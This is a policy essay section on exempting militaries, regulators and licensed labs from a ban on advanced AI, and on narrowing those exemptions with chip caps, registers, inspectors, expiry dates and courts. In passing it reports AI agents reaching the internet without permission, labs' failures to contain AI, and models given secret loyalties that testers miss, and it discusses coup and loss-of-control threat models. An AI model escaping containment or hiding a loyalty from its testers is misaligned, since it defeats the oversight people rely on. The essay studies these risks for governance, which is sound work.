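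## Should governments and licensed firms be exempt, and can exemptions be kept narrow?

A ban without licenses would stop large labs and startups alike, but few governments would want it to stop their armies or safety testers. Some of their reasons are good, but they justify exemptions of very different breadth.

### The case for exemptions

A government that obeys a ban has to worry that another government will secretly break it. If China built a model like Heron in secret and used it to find flaws in American software, the Pentagon might want an equally good model to find those flaws first. Most proposals would let armies keep their existing models, so armies would need an exemption only to build stronger ones.

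Scher and colleagues doubt this kind of defense would be enough. They expect AI to make some attacks, possibly including biological ones, cheap and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers could be ahead for a while. A defensive program can also alarm a rival that can't see what it is for. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the AI law research institute LawAI, says that if American AI pulled far ahead, China could try desperately to catch up. But if its leaders expected permanent American military supremacy, they might choose something riskier.

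Safety researchers have a different reason to want an exemption. Nora Belrose, then at the research group EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that they make progress by testing methods on real models and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would have confined them to GPT-4 and weaker models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had no general-purpose model to study and worked mostly on theory. Belrose thinks much of that work was useless or misleading.

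Belrose also worries about how a pause would end. At the rate she cites, a dollar buys twice as much computing power every 2.5 years, so it would buy 16 times as much after ten years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, models could improve faster than anyone could check them. She opposes any pause, but her arguments could also justify letting a few labs continue carefully.

Belrose's point about research has lost some force since 2023, because a ban today would leave researchers with much stronger models than GPT-4. They could spend years studying why OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission, and would not need to train anything new. But GPT-4 was probably too weak to fail in that way, which supports her view that some problems appear only in more capable models. Scher and colleagues reject the more ambitious plan of having advanced AI do the safety research.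 They think it unlikely that such an AI would already be trustworthy, or that people could get useful work out of an untrustworthy one.

Regulators have the best case for an exemption, because if they couldn't lawfully run a model, they would have to rely on the company's account of what it can do. In 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing center examine their models early, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview while the public had no access to it. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* quotes an Anthropic manager who said the institute's results confirmed a "step change" in hacking ability. This exemption can be narrow, because a tester rarely needs to train a stronger model and never needs to give one to an intelligence agency.

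Lawmakers may also exempt the military because they think the law would not pass otherwise, but they are not always right. In 2005, the Senate voted 90–9 to restrict how the military interrogates prisoners, although the White House had threatened a veto. Some campaigners are also unwilling to concede a military exemption in advance. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants the United States and the rest of the world to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, a ban that would do little if it exempted armies. Exempting the military to get a law passed makes sense only if the law would still prevent most of the danger.

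### The case against

An exemption doesn't make a dangerous system safer. According to LawAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all disclosed failures to contain AI by August 2026. The institute is a government body that specializes in AI safety, so a less experienced defense ministry could hardly expect to do better. If nobody can control a superintelligence, who owns it matters far less than who has enough chips to build it, and exemptions would mostly go to the rich states and large labs that do.

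Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025) that militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, citing the risks they have taken with biology. He expects any government's safety rules to exempt its own military by default, along with companies that work closely with it. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, he argued in 2026 that such exemptions would make the rules fragile. His forecast about militaries is speculative, since private labs currently build the best models. Under American law, contractors also wouldn't automatically share the military's exemption. But he is right that an exempt military could do what the ban is meant to prevent.

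An exempt project would also be hard to stop once it succeeded. Keep the Future Human warns that once somebody has built a powerful system at great cost, people face enormous pressure to use it and a temptation to leak or steal it. A ministry that built Heron "only for research" would face pressure to use it in the first crisis.

Other people worry more about who would control AI than about losing control of it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, point out that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and civil servants who can refuse to work. If AI systems could do those jobs, a president, a general or the head of a lab would need far fewer allies. A leader could fill the army with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could give a model a secret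 loyalty that testers miss. A small group could keep exclusive access to the best models for hacking and strategy.

A law that let only one government project build the strongest AI would give a small group exclusive access to it. If the project were classified, outside testers couldn't check the AI for secret loyalties.

The fear of losing control of AI and the fear of a coup lead to opposite conclusions about how many laboratories to exempt. Suppose each laboratory has a 1% chance of losing control of its AI in a year, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of ten laboratories loses control is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, so exempting a single laboratory makes loss of control much less likely. But ten competing laboratories make a coup harder, because the others could expose or resist the one that tried it. An absolute ban avoids this choice, if governments can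 enforce it.

Licenses for private firms would spread power a little more widely, but officials might choose the wrong firms. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, makes this argument in short stories. In one, a regulator refuses computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work, but approves requests from big AI labs and the defense companies Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. The large firms know the officials, and the forms suit their projects. In another, an outdated rule forces a safety researcher to spend her time fixing a model's trouble recognizing faces, even though she suspects the model has dangerous abilities.

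1a3orn's invented conversations are illustrations rather than predictions, and they are not evidence. The essay's real-world example is American environmental law, which has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but don't cover many similar renewable projects. The list of organizations approved to use Mythos 5 in June 2026 also favored institutions that officials already trusted. In a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that supporters of regulation had thought much about how regulatory capture could make AI more dangerous, not just less competitive.

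### Does a ban without exemptions give governments too much power?

Even if nobody were exempt, governments would have to enforce the ban. Belrose fears that a worldwide pause would require a global government that could become a permanent tyranny. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology, as they did with chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. Stopping one research program would matter greatly to the AI industry but add little to the power states already have. Enforcement need not intrude on ordinary people any more than nuclear controls do, because frontier training currently needs so many specialized chips.

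The reply is convincing for now, but it would be less so in ten years if chips and algorithms kept improving. The book's website concedes that people might by then be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop. The reply also applies better to ordinary users than to AI researchers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that inspectors could interview people who once did restricted research and monitor where they work and live. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but a hostile government could use records from this monitoring to watch its critics among them.

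Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty could help an authoritarian government. They think the alternative is worse, because if a company managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology.

This supports an exemption for testing dangerous models and studying existing ones much more strongly than one for building stronger models. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a distant worry might reasonably allow more. But even a testing exemption could become a cover for building, as vaccine research did for the Soviet weapons program. It therefore needs limits that someone outside the exempt agency can enforce.

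### Naming the agencies

A law can prevent a dispute over whether a "person" includes the government by naming the agencies it binds, but it has to name all of them. The 2005 interrogation law limited the Defense Department, but not the CIA, to the methods in the Army's manual, and Congress didn't extend that limit to other agencies until 2015. An AI law that named only the Pentagon would leave the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department free to build Heron.

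Naming an agency in a law may not keep an exemption narrow if the law also allows waivers. *AI 161 Part 2* describes a 2026 bill that would bar the Defense Department from using lethal autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". But the defense secretary could waive this rule for up to a year at a time in "extraordinary national security circumstances". The article predicts that officials will use such powers routinely, with or without a plausible emergency. The same bill's ban on AI launching nuclear weapons appears to have no loophole, though the military has little reason to want one.

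Courts would enforce the law against a named agency, but they have struggled to enforce laws against agencies when the work is classified. In 1994, workers sued over hazardous waste that they said the Air Force had burned in open pits at Area 51, a secret base in Nevada. The federal waste law expressly covers government agencies, but it lets the president exempt a site for a year at a time. In 1995, President Clinton exempted the base from any duty to disclose classified information under that law, and he later renewed the exemption. The suit prompted environmental officials to inspect the base, but the government kept the results secret, and the courts dismissed the workers' claims in order to protect state secrets. A president with a similar power could exempt a secret data center from an AI ban.

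### Caps on quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention caps how much nerve agent a country may keep for research, and a law could likewise cap an exempt agency's chips. Suppose a testing agency wants to run 100 copies of Heron at once. At 16 chips per copy, it needs 1,600 chips, which together perform 6.4×10¹⁷ useful operations a second.

With that many chips, the agency would need almost six years to train Heron, but it could exceed the treaty draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days. A cap that leaves enough computing for serious tests would therefore also let the agency break a strict limit on training.

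The regulator could fix much of this by restricting which chips can connect to each other. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that can communicate only with others on an approved list. The 16 chips that run one copy of Heron must exchange data quickly, but the 100 groups need to exchange almost none. If chips could connect only within their own group, each group would take four or five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The agency might still train a model across several groups by carrying data between them, but this would be slow and would leave traces that an inspector could find.

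Someone outside the agency would have to control the approved list, or the agency could add more chips to it. The cap also wouldn't cover chips that a classified program bought separately. It would limit the number of copies but not what each one could do, and a hundred copies of an AI that is very good at hacking could do a lot of damage.

Buterin prefers a control that allows no exemptions. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could authorize one data center while shutting down the others. He wants this control for emergencies, when it could cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two.

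Like other chip controls, this one would miss chips already in use and any that a country made for itself. The brake would also be hard to use because it has no exceptions, so a hospital's AI would stop along with the army's. But it is one of the few proposals that would not depend on a government's willingness to restrain its own military.

### Declared sites and outside inspectors

An exemption is easier to police if exempt work can happen only in places inspectors know about. Under the treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It, each country would register its larger clusters with their locations and, where possible, the chips' serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give inspectors two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors confirmed they had been destroyed, so a ministry couldn't report working chips as scrap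 and install them elsewhere.

The draft would also let a majority of a 15-member council order inspections of sites that a country hasn't declared. The United States and China would have permanent seats but no veto, so eight votes could force an inspection of an American military data center. In the version by Scher and colleagues, either country could block the inspection.

This might be weaker in practice than it looks. The accused government would have to approve the inspectors, and a country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit. Governments may also avoid requesting inspections, because a request is a serious accusation and could embarrass the accuser if inspectors found nothing. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed similar inspections since 1997, but no member had requested one by 2025.

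Inspectors can also miss secret work at a site they visit. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha in Iraq while scientists secretly worked on weapons elsewhere in the same complex. Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI sites probably don't exist yet but may appear as governments recognize the military value of AI. A register would therefore work much better if it started before they were built.

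A country can also create its own outside inspectors. In 1988, the US Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which is independent of the Energy Department, to examine safety at the department's nuclear weapons plants. The board's staff hold security clearances, so classification alone doesn't keep them out. A similar board could check what an exempt AI laboratory was training. But the nuclear board can only recommend changes, and the department restricted its access from 2018 until Congress strengthened the board's rights. An AI board would need the power to halt a training run, because a recommendation might arrive after the run had finished.

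### Expiry dates

If an exemption ends after a year, the agency has to justify it again, and the legislature would normally decide whether to renew it. The treaty draft sets a much shorter deadline for emergency changes. The head of its inspection agency could change the limits on training immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

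Renewing an exemption can become a habit. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have renewed it every year since. To avoid this, a law could require a new vote for each renewal instead of letting the president renew the exemption alone.

Legislators also need to know what they are voting on. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators obtain business records, had an expiry date from the start. Congress extended the section several times while the NSA secretly used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Most of the public learned about this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents. The expiry date did eventually help. When the section came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection, which had been going on for years, and it let the section lapse in 2020.

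Another problem with an AI exemption is that the model remains after the permission expires. If a ministry trained Heron lawfully in one year, it would still have the weights in the next. The law would have to specify in advance who would delete them and who would check that they were gone. On a classified network, even a cleared inspector would find it hard to be sure that no copy remained.

### Published criteria and appeals

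Published criteria would let a company or laboratory see whether it qualified for a license or exemption, and a deadline would stop officials from blocking an application by never answering it. Under the treaty draft, a training run below the cap would count as approved if the inspection agency did not respond within 30 days. But the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked. Only governments could appeal against the delay, so a startup would have to persuade its government to appeal.

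Automatic approval is also dangerous if the regulator is short of staff, because the most complicated applications are the most likely to run past the deadline. A better rule would let the applicant ask a court to order a decision after 30 days. The applicant would not have to wait indefinitely, and nobody could train a risky model just because the regulator missed a deadline.

Large firms could still shape the criteria, and officials could keep the decisive tests secret. Criteria limit classified programs even less, since the agency that wants the exemption often decides that it qualifies. The government could at least publish how many exempt projects exist and how much computing they use in total. American intelligence agencies already publish yearly estimates of how many people they target under some surveillance laws. These figures can't show whether a project is safe, but legislators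 could ask questions if the total suddenly doubled. An agency could understate its figures by merging projects or labeling AI training as ordinary computing.

### Supervised access for small researchers

Small research groups could study a restricted model without getting their own copy. The US Census Bureau already lets approved outsiders analyze confidential records in secure facilities, where officials check the results before researchers take them away. In a similar AI facility, a university team could examine Heron's weights, run experiments and publish its findings, but could not download the model.

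A regulator could require a lab, as a condition of its license, to set aside some of its chips for outside researchers. If the lab set aside 1% of the 35,000 chips used to train Heron, those 350 chips could run about 21 copies of the model. This would answer part of Belrose's objection and remove one of the advantages that license holders have over small developers, who already face higher costs relative to their income.

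The lab shouldn't choose the researchers, because it has an interest in refusing the ones most likely to find embarrassing flaws. If the regulator chose them, officials might still favor famous universities, as in 1a3orn's story. A lottery could assign some places to applicants who meet basic security conditions. The treaty draft's approval process would be far too slow for this, since special permission for safety evaluations would need a two-thirds vote of the council, or ten of its 15 members.

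In a classified program, outside researchers would need clearances and could publish only what the agency allowed. They might find a serious flaw and have no right to warn anyone outside. They would still be more useful than no outside researchers, provided the law let them report to an inspector the agency didn't control.

### Courts and inspectors general

Courts can stop a government even in wartime. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and he gave them back. But the seizure was public, and the owners could easily show that it harmed them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a secret surveillance program and lost five to four because they couldn't prove that it would affect them.

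The government can also withhold the evidence. After a bomber crashed in 1948 while testing secret equipment, the widows of three civilians on board sued and requested the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force keep the report secret without showing it to a judge. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance but gave no technical details of the equipment. An agency that had lost control of an AI system would be similarly tempted to hide its mistakes by calling them a state secret.

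Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from the inside, can see more than an outsider. But the defense secretary may block the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive operations or intelligence matters, though he must tell Congress why. Presidents can also fire inspectors general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

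An AI law could give an independent inspector access to every exempt project and the right to ask a court to halt one. The inspector would not have to prove personal harm, and judges with access to classified information could hear the case in private. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already works in secret, but it usually hears only from the government, so an AI court would need a lawyer with a security clearance to argue the other side.

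Employees could also help expose secret projects, and the treaty draft would forbid governments from punishing anyone who reports one in good faith. This protection matters most in classified programs, where inspectors may not know which building to visit until someone tells them.

A ministry might still ignore the court. But if its chips needed regular permission from an outside body to keep running, the court could order that body to withhold permission, and the ministry's data center would stop within days.
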